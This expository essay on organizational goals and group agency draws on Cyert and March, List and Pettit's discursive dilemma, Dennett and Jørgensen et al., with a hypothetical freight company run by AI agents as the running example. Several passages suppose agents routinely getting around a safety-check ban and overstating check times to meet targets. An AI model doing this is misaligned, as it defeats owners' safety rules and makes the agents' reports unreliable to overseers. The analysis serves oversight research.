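Some organization theorists came to think that this view of firms had gone too far. King, Felin and Whetten (2010), in *Finding the Organization in Organizational Theory*, complained that scholars described organizations as collections of individuals, points in a network or bundles of processes, and that nobody was studying the organization itself. Johnsen, in *Who's afraid of organization*, quotes their remark that the organization had become "invisible" as a distinct kind of entity. King, Felin and Whetten proposed treating organizations as social actors. They assumed that other people attribute actions to the organization (external attribution) and that the organization has intentions (intentionality).

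The freight company could easily satisfy the assumption about attribution. Customers would complain to it about a late delivery, and a court would fine it for an unsafe truck. The agents may change what they do in response, so attribution can have practical effects. But Weber had already accounted for such effects by saying that people act on the idea of a collective, and treating a company as an actor does not make it one. The assumption coalition theorists deny is the one about intentions. King and colleagues put it forward as a starting point for research, so persuading someone who rejects it takes a further argument, such as the one List and Pettit offer.

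One can take organizational intentions seriously and still expect them to be patchy. *Organizations as Actors* (2020) examines how large organizations arrive at something like knowledge and action, and describes the disunity these processes should produce, including conflicts of interest and priority among the people involved. On such a view, a company might act as a unit when it buys trucks but as a coalition with conflicting interests when it schedules them.

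Linder and Foss take the individualist side. They ask for *microfoundations*, which explain what happens at one level by what happened earlier at the level below. They distinguish two kinds of account of organizational goals. A constitutive account would reduce the organization's goals to some combination of the goals of its members and other stakeholders. A causal account would use individuals' interactions to explain how the organization's goals arise, change and disappear, and what effects they have.

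One of these accounts might succeed where the other fails. Suppose a customer's complaint led a manager to write the 95 percent target into the fleet agent's instructions, and both the customer and the manager have since left. That history gives a complete causal account of the target. But if we look for someone whose goal the target now expresses, we might find nobody, or only an agent that has the goal because its instructions say so. In the agent's case, the organization's record helps explain the member's goal, rather than the other way round.

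Linder and Foss mainly propose research rather than report results. Their literature review judged that many of the processes connecting individuals' goals with organizations' goals were still poorly understood. Researchers had paid particularly little attention to how goals form, succeed one another and get displaced, which is what someone worried about drift would most want to understand. Linder and Foss also accept that treating a firm as a single actor is harmless for some purposes. An economist studying how a fuel tax will affect freight prices can assume that each company simply seeks profit, but an owner trying to find out why trucks are leaving unchecked can't rely on that assumption.

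### Coalitions without wages or careers

Cyert and March wrote about people, who want salaries and promotions and can resign if they don't get them. The four AI agents at the freight company draw no wages, have no careers and cannot look for work elsewhere. They have no use for a cash side payment, and the manager agent does not need to offer them anything to keep them in the coalition. If conflict in firms came only from private ambitions, a company run by AI agents might have none.

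But the alternation between plans A and B required only two agents, each with its own numerical target, and a rule that let each act on that target. Neither agent needed a private ambition. An owner can create this sort of conflict without noticing by giving every agent its own measure of success. The customer-service department that Ma and colleagues simulated had a similar structure, with local limits and a shared cap. Replacing the fleet agent's model would not help if the new model received the same target, nor would using the same model in all four roles.

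Conflict can also come from the wording of role instructions. A safety agent told to clear its queue has a reason to grant postponements, and a fleet agent whose instructions mention only delivery times has a reason to ask for them. The two could strike a policy bargain that gets the fleet agent a truck and clears the safety agent's queue.

Agents may also answer to different principals. The freight company might rent its pricing agent from a software firm that takes a commission on every narrow delivery window sold, while a lender requires the manager agent to keep a minimum cash balance. The human owner is then one of three parties whose wishes the agents follow, and what looks like drift to the owner might be what the software firm intended. The coalition view applies almost unchanged here, because the agents act for people with different interests.

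Even the political use of information could carry over to AI agents. Cyert and March expected departments to slant their reports when this could influence a decision, and other departments to learn to discount those reports. An agent in a fleet could similarly overstate how long a check takes in order to reduce the number of checks. It would only need a target that longer estimates would help it meet, not a fear of losing its job.

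Employers of people cannot rewrite what their staff care about, but the owner of an AI-run company has a remedy, which is to give all four agents the same written objective, say profit minus a heavy penalty for every unchecked truck. Gibbons describes a model of such groups, the *team theory* of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, in which all members share the same payoffs and differ only in what they know, so their remaining mistakes come from the cost of gathering and passing on information. If the shared objective worked as intended, the fleet and pricing agents would both prefer C to A or B, but they might still fail to find C or to tell each other about it. The owner would also be relying on each agent to pursue the objective in its prompt rather than some other aim it brought to the job.

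## The case that some organizations are agents: List and Pettit

On Cyert and March's theory, a firm could acquire a goal of its own if its members coordinated closely enough. Christian List and Philip Pettit have worked out in detail what such coordination would require. They think that some firms, courts and states literally have beliefs and desires. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) describes their account as realist about group attitudes but individualist in method, because, like the individualists, they do not explain what groups do by any force above the attitudes and behavior of individuals. They therefore have to show how members and their interactions alone could make up an agent.

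### A robot that sets bottles upright

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, explains what an agent is by describing a simple robot that puts fallen objects upright on a table. Its sensors scan the table, and when they detect a glass, cup or bottle on its side, the robot rolls toward it, grips it and lifts it, adjusting its movements to the object's size, shape and position.

The robot's goal is for the objects to stand upright. It also has representations, which are internal states that change with what is on the table and guide its next action. On this definition, an agent is a system organized to reliably form representations of its situation and act on them to achieve its goals. List (2021) gives essentially the same definition in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) uses List's version in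 its account of collective agents such as corporations.

An agent can make mistakes. Poor lighting might mislead the robot about where a bottle is, and the robot might knock a glass off the table while trying to lift it. Like the definition of a goal, this definition of an agent does not require feelings. It is functional, meaning it concerns what a system's states do, whatever the system is made of.

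Because this definition requires representations, Pettit can accept the premise of the reification charge that only something that represents and chooses can have a goal. He denies that only the members of an organization represent and choose.

### New members and new situations

A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit does not count it as an agent, because it copes with only one simple kind of change. An agent has to keep pursuing its goal across a wider range of situations. A group agent also has to keep doing so when its members change their minds or are replaced. The robot is robust in both ways if it can handle a taller bottle lying farther away and still sets bottles upright after an engineer fits a different gripper.

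People can act together without forming a group that is robust in this way. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach the child. We can't tell from how the group is organized what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the strangers had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what helpful individuals would think of. A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in situations its founders never considered.

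A bond market is robust in one way but not the other. Suppose a government borrows heavily and investors demand higher interest on its bonds. Commentators may say the bond market wants the government to spend less. New traders would probably react much as the old ones did, so the pattern does not depend on who is trading. But if the government ignores the higher interest and keeps borrowing, the market cannot decide to try something else, such as lobbying legislators or offering a deal. Some investors might do these things on their own, but we could predict that only by studying those investors.

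A company that wanted the government to spend less could discuss its options at a board meeting, pick one and assign someone to carry it out. If that failed, the board could meet again. Whether a particular company passes the test depends on whether its procedures keep steering it toward the same end.

The owner of the freight company could try both kinds of change. If a new fleet agent running on a different model also finds ways around the ban on postponed checks, the pattern does not depend on one model. But the pattern might still come from the role's instructions, which the new agent inherited. The case that the company has a goal of its own would be stronger if the owner blocked every trick available to the fleet agent and the other agents then took over, using a shared record of which ways around the checks were still open.

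### Three votes on a new route

To act as a single agent, a group needs a set of goals and beliefs that its members can all follow when they act for it. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a single spokesperson or a majority vote of the members could supply this set. Pettit argues that majority voting is an unreliable way to do so, because it can commit a group to contradictory beliefs even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

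Suppose the pricing, fleet and safety agents have to decide whether the freight company should open a new route. All three accept that it should open the route if and only if the route is both profitable and safe. They vote on each question as follows.

| | Is it profitable? | Is it safe? | Should we open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fleet agent | Yes | No | No |
| Safety agent | No | Yes | No |
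| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. Most agents judge the route profitable and most judge it safe, which together are enough to justify opening it, yet most vote against opening it. A company that adopted all three majority answers could not act on them sensibly. The pricing agent might start selling deliveries on the route because the company considers it profitable and safe, while the fleet agent refuses to send trucks there because the company voted not to open it.

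Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. A court may have to find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If three judges vote in the pattern above, a majority finds that there was a contract and a majority finds that the defendant broke it, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) pointed out that any group answering connected questions can face the same difficulty, which they called the discursive dilemma. The group can follow the majority on each question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

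In one of their examples, three workers own a company together and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition, yet all three oppose giving up the pay rise.

### The 2002 theorem

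List and Pettit proved that a large class of voting rules fails to escape this problem. They considered any procedure that turns each member's yes-or-no judgments on a set of connected propositions into a set of judgments for the group. They assumed that the group has at least two members and that the propositions include two independent ones, such as "the route is profitable" and "the route is safe", along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim.

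They wanted the group's judgments to be as orderly as those of an ideally rational person. This means that they should be *complete* (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its denial), *consistent* (the group never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (the group accepts whatever follows logically from the propositions it accepts). They also placed three conditions on the procedure:

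- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments, so no member's opinion has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

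The theorem is that no procedure meeting all three conditions always produces complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments for the group.

The votes on the new route are enough to prove it for three members. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group must treat any two propositions with the same number of votes alike. Two members accept "the route is profitable", two accept "the route is safe", and two, the fleet and safety agents, accept "the route is not both profitable and safe". The group must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has not accepted the denial that the route is both profitable and safe, so completeness requires it to accept that the route is both. That implies the route is profitable, which is one of the propositions we assumed the group does not accept.

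The proof does not assume majority rule, so requiring a two-thirds or unanimous vote would not help. Adding the manager agent would not help either. If it thought the route profitable and safe, two agents would accept that the route is both and two would deny it. The group would have to treat the claim and its denial alike, so its judgments would be either inconsistent or incomplete.

Groups do hold consistent views, so they must give up at least one of the conditions. One option List and Pettit considered is to give up universal domain by encouraging members to converge. Majority voting gives consistent results for an odd number of members if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. The three freight agents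 cannot form such a line, because each disagrees with the other two on one question and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

A group can also drop anonymity by letting one member decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict. Or it can give up completeness and accept only propositions with very broad support. With *k* propositions to decide, counting a proposition and its denial as one, the group stays consistent if it requires more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. For the three questions about the route, that is more than two-thirds, so all three agents must agree. Since they agree on none of the questions, the company would decide nothing. List and Pettit remark that most groups run this way couldn't get anything done.

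The majority's answers to the three questions contradict one another, so a company that answers all three consistently has to depart from the majority on at least one. It can open the route although most of its agents oppose opening it, or it can declare the route unprofitable or unsafe although most of them think otherwise.

### Letting the premises decide

One common solution gives up systematicity. The members vote only on the premises, here whether the route is profitable and whether it is safe, and the group accepts whatever follows. Both premises pass, so the company opens the route, and the two agents who voted against opening it must accept the decision.

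The result would be stranger for the workers who own their company. Each condition for buying the guard has majority support, so under a premise-based procedure they would give up their pay rise, even though every one of them thinks they should not.

The same thing could happen with a safety check. Suppose the freight company's policy lets a truck leave unchecked only if it passed a check recently, its load is light, and waiting would break a contract. One evening, the pricing agent thinks the load is too heavy, the fleet agent thinks the contract allows a delay, and the safety agent thinks the last check was too long ago. Each of them would hold the truck back. But if they vote on each condition separately, all three conditions pass two to one, and a script applying the policy lets the truck leave. If this happened often, the company's conduct could drift in a direction that every voting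 agent would have opposed each time.

The result depends heavily on which propositions count as premises, and List and Pettit acknowledge that a group has no independent way to tell which ones should. The safety agent might be more confident that the truck should stay in the depot than it is about any of the conditions, and might infer that one of them must be false. Whoever decides what the agents vote on may therefore have more influence than any voter. The procedure also assumes that members vote according to their actual judgments, but the eliminativist Moen objects that they may vote strategically.

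Pettit describes a more flexible procedure that deals with questions as they arise. Members vote on each question and check whether the result fits what the group has already decided. If it doesn't, they discuss which judgment to give up, whether new or old. Suppose the freight company records in January that the route is profitable and in June that it is safe, but in September its agents vote against opening the route. They can avoid contradiction by opening it after all or by reversing one of the earlier judgments. If the members won't give up any of these judgments, the group has failed to form a single view and cannot act as one agent on the matter.

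Pettit says that such a group has to make up its own mind, because several consistent answers are available and the members' original votes do not determine which one to adopt. The members themselves do the thinking in this procedure, by noticing the conflict, arguing about it and settling on an answer.

### In what sense the group still depends on its members

Suppose the company uses the premise-based procedure, and the safety agent now thinks the route is profitable but unsafe. The safety and fleet agents still vote against opening it, and the pricing agent still votes in favor. But only the pricing agent now considers the route safe, so the company no longer opens it.

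The company's judgment on opening the route has changed, although no member's judgment on that question has. Knowing what each member thinks about a proposition is therefore not enough to know what the group thinks about it. But the change did come from a member, the safety agent. The members' judgments on all the questions, together with the procedure, determine the company's judgments. List and Pettit (2008) say in *Group agency and supervenience* that the group's attitudes supervene on the members' attitudes set by set, rather than proposition by proposition.

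The procedure has to stay the same because the same votes can produce different results under different rules. If the company took a majority vote on whether to open the route, the votes in the table would keep it closed. Members of a human group sustain its rules by following them, but some of an AI-run company's rules may be in software that none of its agents can alter. The company's judgments would then depend on both the agents and the software that combines their votes, so an overseer who inspected only the agents would miss part of what determines those judgments.

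A group's rationality may depend less closely on its members' rationality than List and Pettit suppose. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* argues that a systematic feedback relationship between the group's rationality and some of its members' behavioral dispositions is probably enough to remove any mystery about group agency. For example, a company might use a program to flag every contradiction in its recorded judgments and send it back to the agents, which could keep those judgments consistent even if each agent tends to contradict itself when working alone.

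### What the theorem establishes

The theorem and the examples show that a group with orderly judgments cannot always adopt its members' majority view on every question. This refutes a simple form of individualism, on which "the company thinks the route should open" means either that most of its agents think so or nothing at all. The company can act on that judgment, sending trucks and signing contracts, even though most of its agents reject it. An individualist can still say that the sentence summarizes the agents' judgments on other questions and the rule for combining them. List and Pettit would agree that the company's judgment depends on nothing else.

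The company's judgment may still be predictable and explainable through its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit infer too much here. On its reading, they start from the premises that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief in one proposition may depend on its members' attitudes to others. They conclude that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals and cannot be predicted from them. The route vote shows that this inference is invalid. Few of the agents accept the company's conclusion, and it depends on their answers to other questions, but anyone who has the table and knows the rule can work it out in seconds. Prediction may be much harder in a company with thousands of connected judgments, but that difficulty would come from the number of judgments, not from the theorem.

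It also doesn't follow that the company is an agent, because the theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments and leaves out desires, plans and action. A panel that answered three questions consistently and then disbanded would meet the requirement of rational judgments but have no lasting goal. To be an agent, the company would also need to use its judgments to pursue goals across situations. The discursive dilemma matters for agency because a group that pursues goals this way needs judgments it can act on, and majority voting alone may not provide them.

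Whether an agent is conscious and whether it has moral standing are further questions. The table robot is an agent without being conscious, and List says moral agency requires more than the kind of agency the robot has. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* separates the claim that group agents exist from List and Pettit's view that we ought to give them certain legal rights and responsibilities. Someone could therefore accept that the freight company is an agent but deny that anyone owes it anything.

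### Keeping a promise as a company

Few people test a company for robustness before treating it as an agent. They order goods from it, rely on what it tells them and sue it if it breaks a contract. Pettit thinks we normally encounter group agents this way, as parties that make commitments and answer for them. He distinguishes committing oneself to an attitude from merely reporting it. If I report that I intend to visit you on Friday and then stay at home, I can say that I was wrong about my own intentions or that I changed my mind. If I *avow* the intention, I can no longer say I was wrong about it, and if I *pledge* it, I can't say I changed my mind either.

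A group cannot easily use the excuse that it was wrong about its own mind. When its members have agreed to follow a spokesperson or a joint procedure, a statement of intention from that source gives the group that intention, because the members will now act on it. The freight company can therefore avow its intention to deliver on Fridays, and if it would gain enough from a customer's trust, it can pledge to do so. Pettit doesn't think it could pledge a belief in the same way, since it may have to revise its beliefs when new evidence arrives.

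An AI agent can write a promise in a company's name, but on this account the promise is the company's only if the other agents treat it as binding. If the manager agent promises Friday deliveries but the fleet agent never checks those promises when it assigns trucks, customers are relying on a commitment that the company is not organized to keep.

Pettit even calls group agents persons, meaning that they present themselves as parties others can rely on. He adds that this describes a role they play and does not give them the moral status that people have.

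### Firms, markets and AI-run organizations

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) cites List and Pettit in suggesting that AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, either by design or through market dynamics. It contrasts these with decentralized economies of AI agents. To apply the distinction, we need to look at how an organization makes decisions, since one called a company may work much like a market.

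*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) divides teams of language-model agents into centralized teams, in which one agent plans for the others; decentralized teams, in which agents deal with one another as equals; and hybrids of the two. A fully centralized team may be a single agent with helpers. Pettit makes this point about groups that follow a dictator, which we might describe as one person who has persuaded others to pursue that person's desires. If the manager agent at the freight company made all the decisions and the other three agents carried them out, an individualist could attribute the company's goals to the manager agent and leave nothing unexplained.

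An online exchange on which thousands of AI agents bid for delivery jobs is at the other extreme. Prices might keep matching trucks to loads no matter how often the bidders changed. But if a bridge collapsed, each bidder would look for its own way around, and the exchange would have no procedure for choosing a response for all of them. The exchange would be more like the bond market. A decentralized team can still become more organized than this. According to *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, agents that keep negotiating can gradually build up a collective memory and shared norms. If those norms included a way to make joint plans and stick to them, the team would be closer to being an agent.

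The best candidates lie between these extremes. In one version of the freight company, the agents record their joint judgments in a shared log, resolve any contradictions they find there, and divide up the resulting work. When the bridge collapses, they settle on a new route, and the fleet agent sends trucks along it even if it was outvoted. When the owner replaces one of the agents, its successor reads the log and carries on. Such a company might meet Pettit's conditions quite well. Its members could still disagree sharply, which List does not regard as evidence against group agency.

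The version of the company that switched every month between a punctual plan and a cheap one would be a weaker candidate for agency, because its fleet and pricing agents never deal with the fact that they keep undoing each other's work. The customer-service department that Ma and colleagues simulated is also a poor candidate, at least if we take its goal to be staying under the shared cap, because it usually overspent.

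AI agents could form a group agent if each reliably did its part, even though Pettit defines group agency as something human beings do together. Human members have to go along with the group knowingly, though perhaps unwillingly, as when a worker takes a job because the alternative is starvation. But Pettit also thinks that a colony of ants or a hive of bees can be an agent, although its members follow more or less mechanical programs. So AI agents could form one whether they are more like employees or more like ants.

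List and Pettit's account fits the goals an organization openly adopts better than the goals people have in mind when they worry about drift. Nobody at the freight company proposed or announced a goal of keeping the trucks moving regardless of the safety policy. If its agents adopted a policy of checking every truck and then kept finding ways around it, the company would look more like an agent that fails to keep its word than one that had decided to pursue a different goal. Pettit does allow that a group can have attitudes it has never stated, and that we may need to attribute these to make sense of its behavior. Pettit's example is modest, though. A group that accepts some premises may also hold an unstated belief that a certain conclusion follows from them. Before attributing to the company a goal that conflicts with its stated policy, we would need evidence that the goal predicts its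 conduct better than the policy does.

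## Goals as predictive patterns, and a formal test for groups of agents

Some philosophers think that predictive success is enough to justify attributing a goal. On their view, someone who says that the freight company wants to keep its trucks moving is predicting what the company will do next. If such predictions keep coming true, and no equally simple description predicts as well, they would say the company has that goal, whatever its agents are like inside.

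The philosopher Daniel Dennett defends a view of this kind in *Real Patterns* (1991). It rests on the intentional stance, the method of predicting a system by assuming it acts rationally on beliefs and desires. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system we can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards." *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) quotes Dennett as holding that we can decide whether the stance succeeds without asking whether the system really has beliefs.

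### What makes a pattern real

Dennett shows how much work the stance can save by imagining a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, in which one simple rule determines every cell's next state from the states of its eight neighbors. A grid of roughly ten trillion cells could contain a machine that runs a chess program. An observer could predict the machine's next move without error by applying the rule to every cell for a few hundred thousand steps. Or the observer could assume that the machine is trying to win and work out its best move. This second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly, but a person can do it without a computer.

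Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, even if no one has thought of that description. In a smaller example, he prints 900 dots in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, then adds random errors. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. Describing the blocks and then listing the errors takes fewer, unless there are too many errors.

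The freight company's record of 900 departures could have a pattern in this sense. Suppose that trucks leave unchecked whenever a check would make a delivery late, with 40 exceptions. Someone who has the delivery schedule can reconstruct the whole record from that rule and a list of the exceptions. With 400 exceptions, the rule would barely shorten the description. Even a short description might describe only a fixed habit, not a goal. Attributing a goal is justified when the shortest good description is of a system choosing sensible means to an end.

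Dennett compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which help us predict how objects will move even though they are not physical parts of them. He contrasts these with his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost. Both points are exactly defined, but only the center of gravity is useful in a theory. The dispute about the freight company is over whether its supposed goal is more like a center of gravity or a lost sock center.

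### From a question of kind to a question of accuracy

The reification charge was about whether a company is the kind of thing that can have a goal. Under Dennett's approach, we instead ask how well attributing a goal to the company predicts its behavior and how much work that saves.

On this approach, people can still reify a company by relying on a goal that predicts its behavior badly. The owner did this by deciding that the company wanted speed. The mistake was attributing that particular goal, and misjudging what a person wants would be the same kind of mistake.

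The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common compromise, that statements about what a group believes are useful but strictly false. Under Dennett's approach, anyone who holds this position has to explain why a false statement keeps predicting correctly. They can't explain it by the statement's popularity, because astrology is popular too, and Dennett observes that people have become rich by selling the elaborate patterns astrologers see in events but never by betting on them.

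Deborah Tollefsen extended the approach to organizations. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), she argued that certain groups are literally intentional agents, and that social scientists have good reason to accept explanations that cite a group's attitudes. She developed the view in *Groups as Agents* (2015). According to Katherine Ritchie's review of the book, Tollefsen treats interpreting a group as an extension of interpreting a person. We assume the group is rational, attribute to it the attitudes a rational agent ought to have, and see whether these attributions explain and predict what it does. If they do, the assumption was justified.

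List and Pettit reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They define an agent by the functions its internal states perform, so an observer has to know something about how a group is organized to tell whether it is an agent. Tollefsen objects that we don't rely on such knowledge when we attribute attitudes to one another, and that requiring it would exclude many groups.

But unlike Dennett, Tollefsen also requires in *Interpreting Organizations* that an agent have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and which carries authority and responsibility. A termite colony would presumably fail this test even if a goal predicted its behavior perfectly. The freight company might pass when it adopts a delivery policy after a joint discussion, but fail when its trucks gradually start skipping checks. Dennett's looser standard is therefore better suited to unplanned drift.

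### Three ways to bet on the freight company

Suppose the owner imposes ten new restrictions, one at a time, and asks three observers to predict whether the company will get around each one. The first observer assumes that the company follows its written policy. The second assumes that it acts to keep its trucks moving. The third simulates all four agents in detail.

| Assumption | Correct predictions | Time per prediction |
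|---|---|---|
| The company follows its policy | 3 of 10 | One minute |
| The company acts to keep trucks moving | 8 of 10 | One minute |
| Each agent behaves as simulated | 9 of 10 | One day |

The goal attribution is much more accurate than the policy for the same effort. The simulation is more accurate still, but the owner may prefer eight good answers today to nine next week. Dennett describes a similar contest between two bettors. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. Both can get rich, and Jones's pattern is still real even though Brown has the better record.

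But the comparison has to include the best description of the members that is quick to use. Suppose the owner could also get eight correct answers, in a minute each, by assuming that the fleet agent does whatever avoids late deliveries. The owner would then gain nothing by attributing the goal to the company, because predicting that one agent would be enough to predict what the company does.

### Agents made of agents

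Dennett's intentional stance seems useful for many systems at two levels, the whole and its parts. We can predict a corporation from its strategy, its departments from their own aims, and its employees from theirs. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit calls such a system a superagent composed of subagents, and uses the intentional stance to decide which groups qualify. Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks good mathematics for describing these systems.

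Kulveit wants a theory that represents the whole and its parts as the same type of object, each with something like goals and beliefs. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should also cover relations between levels, such as a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal, or a superagent that gains agency by reducing its subagents' agency. Kulveit compares the current state of the field to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood a good deal but had no common mathematics.

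One reader's reply to Kulveit gives an example in which two players each have an aim but the pair has none. Each player can choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. In the reply, a choice expresses an aim only if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the single best choice. Tossing the coin can be best for a player who expects the other to outguess any definite choice. Nobody is trying to outguess the pair, so whatever results the pair might prefer, some definite combination, such as heads and heads, would be at least as good as two tosses. Two tosses are therefore never the single best choice for the pair, and so cannot express an aim of the pair.

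### How a mechanism qualifies as an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues provide some of the mathematics that Kulveit asks for. They begin with a *causal game*, a map of what affects what when agents make decisions. A map of the freight company might include the delivery windows on sale, the assignment of trucks and the share of deliveries on time. Each item has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The mechanism for an agent's decision is the agent's policy, which may change when other mechanisms change. For example, if roadworks slow traffic on the bridge, the fleet agent may adopt a policy of sending trucks through the tunnel.

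A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Jørgensen and colleagues count a mechanism as an agent, relative to a given utility function, if it responds rationally to every possible setting of the other mechanisms. Their main standard of rationality is *best response*, which means choosing a policy that maximizes expected utility given what everything else is doing.

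By this definition alone, everything would be an agent. For example, we could assign a parked truck a utility function that gives every outcome the value zero. Standing still would then be a best response, and so would rolling into a ditch or anything else the truck might do. This attribution never leads to a false prediction, but only because it doesn't rule out any behavior.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as one whose behavior also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, even when its immediate inputs are the same. The parked truck doesn't meet this definition. A fleet agent does if it sends the same order over the bridge before the roadworks and through the tunnel afterward. The requirement resembles Pettit's demand that an agent keep pursuing its goal in new situations.

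It does not close the loophole completely. A badly written program might start assigning trucks in alphabetical order whenever the owner changed the company's prices. Its behavior would differ between two settings, and it would still count as an agent relative to a utility function that values all outcomes equally. To learn anything from calling a system an agent, we also have to ask which utility function the observer attributed to it and what it would have done if that attribution were wrong.

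### Replacing many agents with one

To test whether a group is an agent, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model that contains all the members with a simpler model that contains one agent in their place. The observer specifies which parts of the detailed model correspond to which parts of the simple one, and how to translate results and interventions between them. An intervention sets a mechanism from outside, as the owner does by banning postponed checks. The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention that the translation covers,

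*translated results of the intervention on the members = results of the translated intervention on the single agent.*

The two sides must also match when nobody intervenes. Jørgensen and colleagues call an abstraction strong if every change someone could make to the simple model corresponds to at least one change in the detailed model. The group is then a collective agent if the single agent in the simple model responds rationally to some utility function. Agents at both levels fit the same definition, as Kulveit wanted. But the members no longer appear in the simple model, so it cannot describe a company trying to make its own staff more loyal.

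Members can share a goal completely and still fail this test. Suppose the pricing and fleet agents can each use an old booking system or a new one. Both agents value the outcome at 2 if both use the new system, at 1 if both use the old one, and at 0 if they use different systems. If both are on the old system, either would do worse by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick the new system. The detailed model has two stable outcomes and the simple model has one, so they don't match.

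If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both move to the new system and the one-agent model fits. So an owner who gives all four agents the same written objective may not unify the company, because whether they act as one agent depends on how each expects the others to respond as well as on what they want.

### When fixed rules rule out a group agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove Proposition 16, which can rule out group agency without a search through every possible goal. It applies to strong abstractions when two conditions hold. The members of the supposed group agent must have fixed policies, which stay the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and the translation must preserve every difference among the inputs to the group's decision. The group is then not a non-trivial agent, because its members never change their policies and so their combined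 policy cannot change either.

The condition about inputs prevents a mistake that an owner could easily make. A simple script might check every truck before a long trip and none before a short one. If customers start ordering more short trips, the share of trucks checked might fall from 80 to 50 percent. An observer whose model records only "a trip" will think the company has changed its policy, perhaps to save time. Recording the length of each trip would show that the script is doing what it always did.

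The proposition is easy to apply to such scripts but harder to apply to language models. If a model's internal settings stay fixed, we could describe it as a single rule that turns any input text into a response. We could also say that its policy changes when its input includes the news that the owner has banned postponements. The proposition might rule out group agency under the first description but leave it open under the second, so an overseer would have to justify the choice of description before relying on the result.

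### How two parts can pursue a goal that neither has

The *actor-critic* design is common in AI systems that learn from rewards. One part of the system, the critic, is trained to predict the reward for each action as accurately as possible. Another part, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so neither part maximizes the reward itself.

Suppose the fleet agent has this design and its reward is punctuality. The critic correctly predicts that 90 percent of trucks will arrive on time over the bridge and 80 percent through the tunnel, so the actor chooses the bridge. Then a landslide cuts the bridge's on-time rate to 60 percent. The critic has to lower its prediction to remain accurate, and the actor switches to the tunnel. A model with a single agent that maximizes punctuality predicts the same switch.

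Other researchers had already suggested that this one-agent model might describe actor-critic systems. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a version with a single decision, that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-part model and that its agent maximizes the reward. The proof also resolves an apparent conflict between the incentives of the parts and those of the whole. A standard method of analysis, applied to the parts, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state of the world that produces the reward, although the whole system clearly does. Checking the two parts separately would therefore miss this incentive.

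The proof covers interventions on the action, the state of the world and the reward. The one-agent model has no counterpart for the critic, so it does not show what happens if someone tampers with the critic's predictions. If a vandal made the critic overrate the bridge, the actor would keep sending trucks there, however late they arrived. The system pursues punctuality only as long as nobody interferes with the critic, and an owner who wanted to stop that pursuit would have to look at the parts to find out where to intervene.

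### Five simulated countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how closely groups of voters resemble single agents. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen's utility was

*a × q − b × q² − d × Q²*,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country and *Q* is the world total. Citizens gain from polluting industry at home, though less and less as it grows, and they lose from pollution anywhere. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers then lowered citizens' taste for pollution by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and looked at how much each country polluted.

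The simple model replaced each country's voters with one agent whose utility had the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 sampled interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into a change in the country's preferences. The researchers tested it on 500 new interventions and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

They tried three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country picks the pollution level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator rule, it follows the preferences of one randomly chosen citizen.

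| Voting rule | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

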